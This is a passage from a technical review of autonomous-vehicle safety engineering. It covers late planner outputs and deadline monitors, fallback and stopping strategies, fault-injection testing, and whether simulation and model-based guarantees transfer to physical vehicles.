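ORION, which takes just over a second per plan, missed all 36,000 of its deadlines and never left the start, so it had no collisions. Without a deadline, it had completed 97% of the route distance. SimLingo also stayed still and avoided collisions when Huang and colleagues shortened its deadline to 200 milliseconds, so counting only collisions would make the shorter deadline look safer. TCP, an older and smaller planner that takes 63 milliseconds per plan, completed as much of its routes under both deadlines as it had without one.

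These results show that lateness can cause collisions, but repeating the last command is also a particularly bad way to handle a late plan.

### Old commands and old plans

A command is only a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting. With a plan, a controller can compare the car's position with where it should be and correct any difference.

Suppose a car is rounding a curve with a 50 m radius at 10 m/s, which takes 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The road straightens just as the plans stop arriving. If the controller holds the last steering angle, the car keeps turning and is about ½ × 2 × t² meters off course after t seconds. That is 0.25 m after half a second and 2.25 m after 1.5 seconds, far enough to leave its lane. If the controller tracks the last plan instead, the car straightens, because the plan included the end of the curve.

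Tracking an old plan can also worsen performance, since a new plan might have differed from it. Huang and colleagues prove that this loss in performance is at most proportional to the difference between the two plans, provided the controller steadily reduces any deviation from the path. When the vehicle was turning, one model's plans made half a second apart differed by an average of 1.36 m at the point where they were farthest apart.

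Tracking corrects only errors in the car's own position. If another car cuts in after the camera captured the scene, the old plan can lead straight into that car, no matter how accurately the controller follows the path. In crowded traffic, this is the more important limitation.

In another simulation, Huang and colleagues froze the camera images at random for up to 1 or 3 seconds, while the planners kept planning with current speed and position. SimLingo still had no collisions, and TCP's collision rate rose from 7% to at most 20%. This is only indirect support for following old plans, because the freezes were intermittent and new plans kept arriving. Huang and colleagues warn that tolerating old images doesn't show that a car can tolerate old plans.

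A controller also has to be designed to handle late plans. Huang and colleagues tried three add-ons that passed late plans to an unchanged controller. One never ran, and another stalled early on its first route. The third completed 7% of the distance and collided on every route, because the controller treated each plan as starting at the car's current position. The first points of a late plan were already behind the car, so the path folded back on itself.

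If the delay is predictable, the planner can allow for it. *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that starts each plan from where it expects to be when the calculation finishes. A car could do the same, but it would also have to predict how other road users will move in the meantime.

### Tests on a full-scale vehicle

Huang and colleagues then tested five models on a full-size electric van. The 143 m route had a straight section followed by a right turn, and the van drove at up to 4 m/s (14 km/h) with a safety driver at the controls. The van's controller followed the newest plan. The team set a limit of 1.2 seconds on end-to-end latency, which is the time between capturing the newest camera image used for a plan and finishing that plan. A model passed if 95% of its plans met the limit while the van was parked.

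| Model | Score on the NAVSIM benchmark | Median time in the network | End-to-end latency (95th percentile) | Trips finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.1 | 0.05 s | 0.77 s | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | – | 0.11 s | 0.88 s | 5 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.3 | 0.56 s | 1.01 s | 4 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | 0.74 s | 1.204 s | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVA | 91.2 | 1.03 s | 1.58 s | 0 of 5 |

The two models with the highest benchmark scores exceeded the time limit and never finished a trip. Both would have met the limit if Huang and colleagues had timed only the network, as developers often do. DriveVA needed another 0.12 seconds to prepare the images and 0.34 seconds to process and publish the plan. LTF's network was very fast, but while the van was moving, the software spent about 0.6 seconds waiting for an image from a side camera.

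A plan also keeps aging after it arrives. Each DriveVA plan was 1.5 seconds old on arrival and stayed in use for another 1.5 seconds, until the next one replaced it. The image used to make the current plan was therefore typically about 2.3 seconds old. At 15 m/s, a car would travel 34 m in that time.

Latency measured in a laboratory may not apply to a vehicle, even one with the same type of graphics processor. When Huang and colleagues ran the van's usual software, including three display tools, ReCogDrive's median time in the network rose from 0.63 to 1.33 seconds. The display tools, which are intended for engineers, caused most of the slowdown and could make a planner miss its deadlines.

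The trip results are weaker evidence for the latency limit than they appear in the table, even though they match it perfectly. ReCogDrive missed the limit by only 4 milliseconds, and Huang and colleagues agree that this gap cannot explain five failed trips.

DriveVA was too slow, and it may also have planned badly. In an earlier test on a different route, a safety driver took over from it seven times. A reviewer who didn't know which controller was in use attributed four of those takeovers to bad plans, two to outside causes and one to an old command. The old command came from the controller that held each command until the next plan arrived. The controller that tracked plans needed about as many takeovers per minute, so the test doesn't show that tracking is safer. The van moved at no more than 1.5 m/s, and at that speed even a poor response to a late plan may do little harm.

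The best evidence about lateness itself comes from tests in which Huang and colleagues deliberately delayed LTF's plans. With an extra 0.5 seconds of delay, the van finished all three trips smoothly. With an extra second, it still finished all three, but the steering wheel moved in jerks. With two extra seconds, the steering swung more and more widely, and the safety driver had to take over on both trips because the van left its lane. At that delay, the plans were typically 3.9 seconds old and each covered only four seconds, so the controller often had no valid plan left to follow.

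Delay alone can therefore cause a failure. But LTF finished every trip with plans about as old as DriveVA's, which suggests that lateness was not DriveVA's only problem. LTF's success also means that the 1.2-second limit was stricter than LTF needed at this speed.

The limit might be too loose for faster traffic. With one second of added delay, the van drove about 9 m on old information, a distance that a car at 15 m/s covers in 0.6 seconds. If the tolerable delay depends on the distance traveled, it would be much shorter at city speed than in these tests.

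A plan that arrives on time can still be bad. Huang and colleagues trained LTF further on 2,667 local samples, which reduced its average error on a separate recorded trip from 1.12 m to less than 0.9 m. On the road, however, the retrained version drifted out of its lane on both of its trips, although the original had finished all five of its own. Further training cannot fix late plans because it doesn't make the network run faster, and one retrained model ran 13% slower.

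The study tested one vehicle on quiet roads, and five successful trips are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. Most failures on the 143 m route were failures to stay in the lane, so they provide little evidence about avoiding collisions in crowded traffic.

### A clock beside the planner

A crashed planner can't report its own failure, so something else has to detect it. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Moller, Neher and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, proposes a monitor that runs on a separate small computer, with an operating system that guarantees when each task will run.

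The monitor waits for a trajectory and records when the last valid one arrived. At each time t, it checks whether

t − t_recv ≤ T_max

where t_recv is that arrival time and T_max is the longest acceptable wait. If a trajectory arrives in time, the monitor checks that the car can physically follow it and reports a pass or a fail. If the wait exceeds T_max, it reports a fail without needing to know whether the planner was slow, found no solution or crashed. Other software can then start a fallback.

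Checks took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and none of 800 consecutive checks took more than 1.2. A much faster computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds but took up to 1.5. The slower computer is the better choice for a monitor because its longest delay is shorter and more predictable.

As of July 2025, Moller and colleagues had not completed the time-limit logic or the fallback, and the monitor didn't check for collisions. They also had not tested the design on a vehicle.

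The rule also measures only the time between plans, so it can miss plans based on old information. On the van, LTF's plans arrived about 0.09 seconds apart, but each was already about 0.8 seconds old. A monitor with a limit of 0.1 seconds would usually have accepted them. To catch old information, the monitor would need the capture time of the sensor data behind each plan.

The van had a simpler timer. Each plan ran out four seconds after its camera image was taken. The controller then held the last command, and it stopped the van if no new plan arrived within another 1.5 seconds. At its top speed, the van could travel 22 m in those 5.5 seconds. A car at 15 m/s would travel more than 80 m, so a timer suitable for a slow test could be dangerous in city traffic.

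### Choosing a fallback

Once the car detects that it has no new plan, it needs a fallback. *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (Emam and Gerdts, 2025) compares three options for a planner that repeatedly solves an optimization problem.

The solver starts by treating the road as empty, then narrows the permitted corridor in 20 steps until it excludes every obstacle. If time runs out partway, the software checks the latest path against the full set of constraints and uses that path only if it satisfies them all.

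If no new plan arrives in time, the software takes the part of the last plan that the car has not yet driven, adjusts it for small differences between the car's predicted and actual positions, then checks that it is still safe.

A second solver, which can run on a separate controller, looks for a path that stops the car inside the permitted corridor.

Emam and Gerdts imitated a time limit by capping the solver at 30 iterations, so they didn't test real delays. In a simulated passage between two stationary obstacles, the planner got through when it used partial solutions or stopping plans, but not when it reused the last plan. Partial solutions gave a smoother ride than stopping plans. In an easier overtaking test, every version succeeded. Two scenarios are not enough to rank the methods in general.

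A stopping plan computed at the last moment can also be late. In the harder scenario, the stopping solver took an average of 20 milliseconds, compared with 14 for the basic planner.

Pek and Althoff avoid this problem by storing a verified fallback in advance, and *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* does the same. In the induction argument behind this method, a missing plan is equivalent to a rejected one, so a missed deadline doesn't break the guarantee. This is the best argument that a fallback can handle late plans. It assumes that the car can still read and follow the stored trajectory after the planner crashes, so the controller or a separate computer should hold a copy.

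A planner that is often late isn't useful, even with a perfect fallback. At ten plans a second, a planner that misses one deadline in 1,000 would trigger the fallback every 100 seconds on average. If the car waited for three misses in a row before using the fallback, that would happen about once in three years of continuous driving if misses were independent. But a crowded scene or a busy processor can delay many consecutive plans, so misses are likely to come in groups, and developers need to measure how often they do.

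Some systems also have a last resort for when no plan passes the check. *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes, but without the assurance of a checked plan. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead picks the command that delays the predicted violation longest, which at least gives other drivers time to react. *Mosaic* (2026), which combines a learned planner with PDM-Closed, uses an emergency stop and raises its braking from 4.05 to 8 m/s².

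At 15 m/s, this harder braking shortens the stopping distance from 27.8 m to 14.1 m. But a driver behind who takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² would need a gap of about 20 m instead of 6 m. In dense traffic, braking harder to avoid a collision in front could therefore cause one behind.

### Deadlines based on how long a plan stays safe

A fixed limit on how long a car waits for a new plan before braking doesn't account for its speed or its distance from obstacles. Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s toward a stationary queue 40 m ahead, can brake at 4 m/s² and must stop 2 m short. It needs 12.5 m to stop, so it can continue for 25.5 m, or about 2.5 seconds, before braking. At 15 m/s it needs 28.1 m to stop and can continue for only 0.7 seconds. A fixed limit of 1.2 seconds would make the car brake earlier than necessary at 10 m/s and too late at 15 m/s.

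*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) turns this idea into a general method for an indoor robot. The robot uses a language model to interpret signs and delivery requests, which can take most of a minute while people walk around it.

The software tests braking times from now to 10 seconds ahead, in steps of 0.2 seconds. For each time, it predicts the robot's path until the robot stops. It widens that path to allow for errors in the robot's motion, and surrounds each pedestrian's predicted position with a circle that grows over time. The deadline is the latest braking time for which the robot stays clear of walls and these circles until it stops.

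The robot follows its current plan until the deadline and then brakes, whether or not the language model has answered. If an answer arrives before the deadline, the software plans a new route and checks it from the area where the robot should be when it switches to that route. It adopts the route only if the check finishes before the switch.

In one set of tests, this approach reduced late arrivals by 64% compared with stopping whenever the language model was working. The robot never hit anything while moving in 81,000 simulated missions. The safety margins come from conformal prediction, so they depend on people moving as they did in the calibration data. That condition would be much harder to meet for a car, because other drivers may cut in or brake unexpectedly. A developer could use worst-case predictions instead, but the deadline would then often be close to zero in dense traffic.

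### Whether stopping is safe

Most of these remedies end with a stopped vehicle. In Iqbal's simulations, the check ignores contact once the robot has stopped. Pedestrians who never gave way walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the main missions. In live tests, where an onboard computer controlled a simulated robot, the figure was 32%. Real people would usually walk around it, but a driver may not have enough time to avoid a stopped car.

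Suppose a car stops in a lane where traffic is moving at 15 m/s, and a van hides it from the next driver until that driver is 25 m away. With a one-second reaction time and braking of 6 m/s², the driver would hit it at about 37 km/h. The stopped car would not be at fault under nuPlan's rule or the definition in *REFINE*, but stopping there would have contributed to the crash.

Robotaxis have stopped in traffic for reasons other than a late plan. On July 4, 2026, some of Waymo's cars ran out of charge after fireworks in San Francisco and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*) for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Some had to be towed, Waymo blamed congestion, and nobody reported an injury, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks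 traffic*. A driver elsewhere waited 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at an intersection before calling the police, according to *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. That is one person's account, and the cause is unclear.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo said its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. According to the company, the outage caused a surge of these requests, and slow replies contributed to cars stopping and added to the congestion. The cars' planners may have been working on time while the cars waited for confirmation.

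Moving out of the way can be worse than staying still. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Cruise acknowledged that the software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still.

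A safe fallback must account for where the car will stop and what is around it. In a traffic jam, stopping in the lane may only cause a delay. On a fast road or in a junction, continuing slowly to a safer place could be better, if the car still has a verified path. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, reports that extending a logical safety guarantee to the physical motion of a high-speed emergency stop remains a significant challenge.

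### Fault-injection tests

Developers could settle much of the disagreement by causing these failures deliberately. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes each injected fault by its type, start time, duration, severity and expected hazard. The paper applies this scheme to faulty commands, such as one that skips a checkpoint. In its simulations, monitors that checked only for immediate driving dangers detected none of these faults, and the car often failed its mission without driving unsafely.

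The same scheme would work for missing plans. Testers could delay a plan by 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, make the solver report that it found nothing, or shut down the planning process. Each fault should last for one planning cycle in some runs and several seconds in others. Because a fault on an empty road may do no harm, testers should start some faults just before another car cuts in or a pedestrian steps out.

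Testers should run the same planner with each response to a missing plan: holding the last command, tracking the last plan, following a stored fallback, and braking at a deadline calculated from the scene. Simulated traffic would need to keep moving while the planner computes, and the simulated drivers behind the vehicle would need realistic reaction times. Testers could then repeat a smaller selection of these tests at city speed on a track with foam cars, using the vehicle's actual computers.

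For each combination, the results should include the number of collisions (counting those between other vehicles), how long the car stood in a traffic lane and whether it finished the route. If 300 faults led to no collisions, the rule of three would put the collision rate below 1% per fault, with 95% confidence. If such a fault occurred once in 100 hours of driving, the upper bound would be one resulting collision in 10,000 hours.

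Developers could treat occasional late plans as a performance problem if stored fallbacks kept collisions rare and stops brief, even when faults occurred at the worst moments. If collisions still rose with the delay, or following drivers kept running into the stopped car, developers should reject a planner that misses its deadlines often enough to create that risk.

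## Whether results from simulation and models hold on physical vehicles

Running most fault tests in simulation and a few on a track makes sense only if the same runs usually end in a collision in both. Some researchers and regulators think simulated results can support a safety claim if the developer first qualifies the simulator, which means showing through physical tests that it is accurate enough for a stated purpose. EU approval rules already allow this. Others would use a simulator only to find faults, because a planner that passes a simulated test may still fail on the road. Proofs apply to a mathematical model of the car, so it is also uncertain whether they hold for the physical car.

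*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding physical one, and argues that its importance depends on how people use the results. For example, a simulator that slightly overstates braking performance might still identify the better of two planners, but it would underestimate how often each one collides.

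### False confidence and false alarms

A planner that passes in simulation but fails on the physical car gives engineers false confidence. If a planner fails only in simulation, the failure is a false alarm, and engineers may look for a fault that the car doesn't have.

Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 18.75 m to stop from 15 m/s once the brakes engage. In a simulator that models its braking as 7 m/s², the car stops in 16.1 m. If an obstacle is 17 m ahead when braking begins, the simulated car stops in time but the real one hits it. If the simulator uses 5 m/s² instead, the simulated car needs 22.5 m, so it hits obstacles 20 m away that the real car would avoid.

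Both simulators give the right result for an obstacle 10 m or 30 m away. The error changes the result only when the vehicle narrowly hits or misses something, which is common in dense traffic because gaps are short. A search for the mildest situation in which a planner fails is designed to find these narrow cases, so small simulator errors can affect many of its results.

False confidence is usually the more serious problem, and a developer can reduce it by requiring a margin in simulation. In this example, with the 7 m/s² brakes, requiring the simulated car to stop with 3 m to spare would prevent it. Stricter requirements also produce more false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting how often each kind of error occurs.

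### Where the gap arises

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts. A tester can simulate each part, use the real thing or combine the two.

- The scenario includes the road and the weather. A simulated road may have the same grip everywhere, while a real one has a patch of ice.
- The road users include drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Simulated drivers may leave gaps that impatient commuters would close.
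- Perception covers the sensors and what they report. A simulated camera may never face glare or get dirty.
- Localization is the car's estimate of its own position and motion. A small sideways error matters in a narrow lane.
- Vehicle dynamics covers the steering, brakes and tires.
- The computing hardware runs the driving software. Plans can arrive later on a car's computer than in a laboratory, as happened on the electric van.

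Testers can mix real and simulated parts, so the label "real-world test" is not very informative by itself. In some tests, a physical car drives on an empty track while its software receives simulated traffic. These tests use the car's real brakes and computers, but the other drivers behave no more realistically than they would in a simulator.

### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measured the gap between simulation and reality or tried to reduce it, with about 76% trying to reduce it. Most focused on perception or on the realism of scenarios and road users. Only two modeled the timing of the computing hardware, although late plans alone can cause a vehicle to leave its lane.

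Making one part of a simulation more realistic doesn't necessarily make the test results more reliable. If a simulated camera image is too clear, the planner may detect a pedestrian earlier than it would on the road, brake earlier and avoid a collision that would have happened with a physical vehicle. To show that the image matters, a researcher has to trace the error from detection through braking to the collision outcome. A more realistic image might not change the driving at all, while a tiny timing error could turn a near miss into a collision.

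Few studies collect the measurements needed to trace an error from one step to the next. Lambertenghi and colleagues group the measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle motion and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family. Nine of these cover at least three families, and three cover all four. Even these studies may not have traced errors between steps, and the mapping does not show how many did.

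The most useful figure for a developer deciding whether to trust simulated failures would be how many recur on a physical vehicle. The mapping includes studies that compare simulated and physical tests, such as one in which Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation and ran matching ones with a real vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues write that simulated failures may transfer only partially, but they don't report how many recurred.

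A single recurrence rate could also mislead, because it depends on which failures the testers repeat. In the example of the simulator that brakes at 5 m/s² when the car can manage 6 m/s², the simulated car hits obstacles closer than 22.5 m and the real car hits those closer than 18.75 m. If obstacles appear at distances spread evenly between 10 and 30 m, about 70% of the simulated failures would recur. If the testers repeated only the mildest failures, with obstacles between 20 and 22.5 m away, none would recur, even though the simulator is the same.

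The mapping covers only peer-reviewed work, so it leaves out comparisons that companies have kept private. Those companies may have much better evidence than the published studies provide, but outsiders can't check it.

### From a simulator to a full-size van

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report one of the few experiments to take driving policies from simulation to a full-size vehicle. They trained the policies in the CARLA simulator, which provided a perfect overhead map of the surroundings and direct control of the steering and pedals, neither of which is available on a real van.

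Before using the van, Huang and colleagues measured in simulation how much performance fell without these advantages. With both, a policy called DriveVLM-RL succeeded on 57% of test routes. Its success rate fell to 37% when it had to output a path curvature and a speed for a separate controller to carry out. When they also replaced the perfect map with one reconstructed from a single camera, the rate fell to 27%, even though the policy had trained with the new inputs. Each figure comes from three sets of ten routes, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

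The reconstructed map had errors that matter for avoiding collisions. It labeled 51% of the image as road when the true share was 31%, and the vehicles it showed barely overlapped with their true positions.

Researchers ran two policies, DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL, on an electric van without further training. DriveVLM-RL had learned from a reward based on how a scene developed over several images, and VLM-RL from a simpler reward based on single images. Each policy had 20 attempts in each of three situations.

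| Situation | DriveVLM-RL successes (of 20) | VLM-RL successes (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 | 14 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 15 | 2 |

These results show that a policy can learn in simulation and then control a real van. They are much weaker evidence that the policy's performance in simulation predicted its performance on the van. In the final simulated tests, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 8 of 30 runs and VLM-RL in 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DriveVLM-RL also collided in slightly more runs (9 compared with 8), although its collisions were less severe. The simulated tests therefore ranked the policies correctly by success but gave little indication of how much their success would differ on the van.

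The two sets of tests also used different situations. The simulated routes had dense traffic and traffic lights, while the van drove at no more than 15 km/h in isolated scenes, with a safety driver ready to take over. The van's higher success rate therefore doesn't show that the simulator was too strict. To find out, Huang and colleagues would have needed to simulate the scenes the van faced.

### Changing the other drivers can reverse a ranking

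Simulated road users can affect a planner's score as much as the planner itself does. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM traffic with vehicles controlled by a trained diffusion model, which updates their trajectories ten times a second as the scene changes. The model controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, which the software selects by distance, relative speed and direction. The others replay their recorded movements.

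The roads, planners and scoring formula stayed the same. Each column of the table gives the average score out of 100.

| Driver of the ego vehicle | Hard set, IDM traffic | Hard set, learned traffic | Random set, IDM traffic | Random set, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 67.33 | 91.64 | 90.62 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 | 83.21 | 88.46 |
| Replayed human driving | 68.80 | 85.85 | 75.86 | 94.25 |

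On the hard set, PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by more than six points in IDM traffic but loses by more than eight in learned traffic. On the random set, PDM-Closed's lead shrinks from about eight points in IDM traffic to two in learned traffic. A developer who tested only with IDM traffic might therefore choose a planner that does worse among less predictable drivers.

The learned traffic is closer to recorded traffic in several respects. Peng and colleagues compared how often vehicles came within a given time of colliding. IDM traffic scored 0.0615 and the learned traffic 0.0149, where zero is a perfect match with the recordings. The learned vehicles also change lanes and squeeze past one another, whereas IDM vehicles stay in the center of their lanes.

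That doesn't show which ranking would hold on the road. Diffusion Planner and the traffic network use similar methods and both learned from human driving, so the planner may have benefited from traffic that behaved as it predicted. The large improvement for replayed human driving comes partly from the test's design, because many of the other vehicles also replay their recordings, and their recorded paths already fit around the human's.

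The scores also combine collisions with progress and comfort, and Peng and colleagues don't report collisions separately for each planner. On the hard set with learned traffic, Diffusion Planner avoided serious failures in 84% of scenes and PDM-Closed in 81%, a much smaller gap than the one between their scores. These failures also include leaving the road and making almost no progress. The reversal is good evidence that the choice of simulated drivers can change which planner scores higher, but it doesn't show that PDM-Closed would hit more cars on the road.

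### World models that leave out the crash

A driving world model is a network that generates video of what a car's camera might show next. Given the current image and a planned path, it can act as a simulator or help a planner compare possible actions. Developers train these models mostly on ordinary driving, in which dangerous situations nearly always end safely, so the models may learn never to predict a crash.

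Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested whether driving world models reproduce real crashes in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). They gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, a dashcam image from half a second before impact in each of 100 real crashes, along with the path the car followed. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%.

The models often avoided the crash by making the car in the video depart from the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping. In other cases, the vehicle ahead matched the car's speed, so the gap never closed, or the other vehicle vanished. A planner that tested its actions in such a simulator could drive straight at a crossing van and appear safe.

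The team then trained a model on ordinary driving and real accident videos, with extra emphasis on the parts of the image showing other road users. This model generated a collision in 86% of the same 100 cases, so the failure isn't inherent to video models. However, the training and test footage came from separate parts of the same collection, so the model might do worse with other cameras or in other countries.

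Training on crashes also raised the false-alarm rate. The new model generated a crash in 8% of 50 crash-free clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from nuScenes, no model exceeded 1%. A false-alarm rate of 8% would be a problem if real collisions were rare. If 10 of 1,000 such situations ended in a crash, the model would correctly generate about nine crashes and falsely generate about 79.

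A small physical test supported the same conclusion. A person drove a van toward a pedestrian dummy that crossed its path, and the team used recorded images to check whether each model would favor continuing or braking. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model favored braking every time, while Vista did so in 30% of cases. The new model also favored braking too early in 10% of the earlier images. The test had only six trials, and neither model controlled the van.

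A generated failure can also be an artifact of the generator. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers count a run as evidence only if the requested situation occurred and the outcome is plausible. For example, a request for a pedestrian on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with no pedestrian. The paper also excludes duplicates, so that one repeated failure isn't counted as many. Of 360 runs requested from one generative simulator, 304 ran in full. Counting all 360 would have overstated the amount of testing, and even a complete run can contain an implausible collision.

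### Carrying a guarantee from a model to a car

Engineers can keep a proof valid despite an imperfect model by measuring the model's error on the car and enlarging the safety margin to cover it.

For example, in a model, the brakes might respond after 0.3 seconds and then slow the car at 6 m/s². From 15 m/s, the car covers 4.5 m before braking and 18.75 m while braking, a total of about 23.3 m. Engineers then measure 59 emergency stops on a track. In the longest, the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond and slow the car at 5.5 m/s². That stop takes about 26.5 m, which is 3.2 m longer than in the model.

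If an obstacle is 25 m ahead, the model predicts that the car will stop almost 2 m short of it. In the worst measured case, the car would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s (14 km/h). Adding 3.2 m to the required distance makes the checker reject the plan.

Confidence in the margin depends on the number of tests. If future stops resemble the 59 measured ones, there is 95% confidence that no more than 5% of them will be longer than the longest measured. Lowering that 5% to 1% takes 299 stops. Dry-road tests would not provide this assurance in the rain, where the car would need 38 m to stop with braking of 3.5 m/s² and the same delay.

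The margin must also depend on the car's speed. Braking at 5.5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² adds 1.7 m to the braking distance at 15 m/s but 6.8 m at 30 m/s. A single margin would be too small at high speed or unnecessarily large at low speed.

The Backup-Horizon filter's 10 cm clearance depends on cars moving exactly as predicted. A realistic allowance for errors in braking, steering and position might require much larger gaps, which would let fewer cars through a roundabout. In crowded traffic, another driver can cut in when there is even 3 m of extra space.

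### Simulation-gap functions

A simulation-gap function sets a separate margin for each state and action. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator whose results vary randomly. They look for a function γ such that

|E[f̂(x, u, w)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

Here x is the robot's state and u is its action. The model predicts the next state f, and the simulator produces the next state f̂. E is the average over the random variation w. The inequality applies to each part of the state, such as the position along one axis.

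The researchers first choose sample states that cover the whole area in which the robot can move. For each sample and each possible action, they run the simulator 1,000 times and compare its average result with the model's prediction. They then fit a function that is at least as large as every difference, and enlarge it to allow for random error in the averages and for states between the samples. The enlarged function is called γ. Under this approach, a controller is safe if it works even when the next state differs from the model's prediction by as much as γ.

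In the main test, a simulated TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on an earlier method that ignored random variation collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. Another test applied the method to a simulated pendulum.

Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the random variation is limited and that nearby states lead to similar results. The second assumption is reasonable for a robot on a flat floor but less so for a car that may suddenly hit ice or a curb.

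The guarantee, reported as about 96% for the robot, also covers only the average trajectory. Suppose a car stops 3 m short of an obstacle in half its runs, and in the other half would need 1 m more than it has to stop. Its average stopping point is 1 m short of the obstacle, but it crashes in half its runs.

The simulated runs are more convincing than the certificate. The published bound on the error in each position coordinate is about 0.11 m for a time step of 0.01 seconds, but at top speed the robot moves only 0.01 m in that time. If errors that large could recur in every step, no controller could reliably correct them.

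The method's largest limitation for driverless cars is that it bounds the difference between a model and a simulator, so the certificate extends to a physical robot only if the simulator is accurate. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap with real-world data. For a car in dense traffic, that would mean sampling the positions and speeds of many nearby vehicles, and the number of combinations would quickly become unmanageable.

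### Statistical promotion tests

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, start with a policy that already operates safely in the real environment. They train a possible replacement in simulation, then use recordings of the current policy to estimate how the replacement would perform. The replacement takes over only if it passes this test, so the method does not require trusting the simulator.

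The calculation resembles importance sampling, but it weights the planner's decisions instead of the scenes. It estimates how a proposed planner would perform using only drives made with the current one. Suppose the current planner enters a certain kind of gap half the time and otherwise waits. In 1,000 merges, it enters 500 times and forces another driver to brake hard in five of them. It waits 500 times, and someone behind brakes hard once. The proposed planner would enter 80% of the time, so each merge in which the current planner entered counts as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 merges, and each one in which it waited counts as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimate for the proposed planner is 5 × 1.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 8.4 hard-braking events per 1,000 merges, compared with six for the current one.

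Tangri and Calliess calculate an upper bound on this kind of cost and promote the new policy once the bound falls below a chosen limit. Testers can check the bound as often as they like as data arrive, and the risk of error will not exceed the stated level.

They also limit the chance of ever promoting an unsafe policy. In the simplest version, the first test may use half of the permitted error probability, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on. These fractions never add up to more than one, so a company could keep updating its software indefinitely without exceeding the limit. A bad simulator can waste time by producing candidates that fail, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

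The guarantee has demanding assumptions:

- The first policy is safe, or a separate test has shown with high confidence that it is.
- Nobody uses the test recordings to train or select the new policy.
- Trips are independent, and the environment doesn't change.
- There is a known limit on the cost of each step and on the weight that any recording can receive.

The limit on the weights restricts how different the new policy can be. Ten decisions with a weight of 1.6 each multiply to a weight of about 110 for the whole trip, so a single unusual trip can dominate the estimate. The method also requires some randomness in the current policy. A planner such as PDM-Closed always executes its best-scoring trajectory, so its recordings don't show what would have happened if it had chosen another.

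Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that navigates around hazards, and a character that crosses a grid with icy tiles. The "real" environment in each task was another simulation with different settings. Across 20 training runs per task, the method kept the share of unsafe deployments within its 10% lifetime limit. It also earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe.

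None of these tasks involves a road vehicle or dense traffic. In two of them, the method could use up to 10 million steps of "real" data, or more than 11 days of continuous driving at ten steps a second. A fleet could collect that much, but serious collisions are much rarer than the costs in these tasks. A developer would need far more data to test for them directly, or would have to measure a more common event, such as hard braking, and show that it predicts collisions. Road conditions and human behavior also change over time, which would violate one of the assumptions.

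### How Euro NCAP qualifies virtual tests

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, combines virtual and physical tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that under its protocol, the simulation model must first qualify, and physical tests then verify the results. This gives the simulator a limited role in the assessment without assuming that it is accurate in every situation.

Under the protocol, the simulated car can receive perfect information about other road users (idealized perception). If it does, a good result supports a claim about how the car responds to a cyclist it has detected, and a separate test has to cover detection.

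UN guidelines on testing automated vehicles also recommend comparing virtual and physical results. Under them, developers should justify using a simulator in situations where they have not checked it. For example, developers whose braking model matches the car at 15 m/s need further evidence before relying on it at 30 m/s. An update to the planner or a new sensor can also make an earlier comparison out of date, though a change to the camera does not necessarily require new brake tests.

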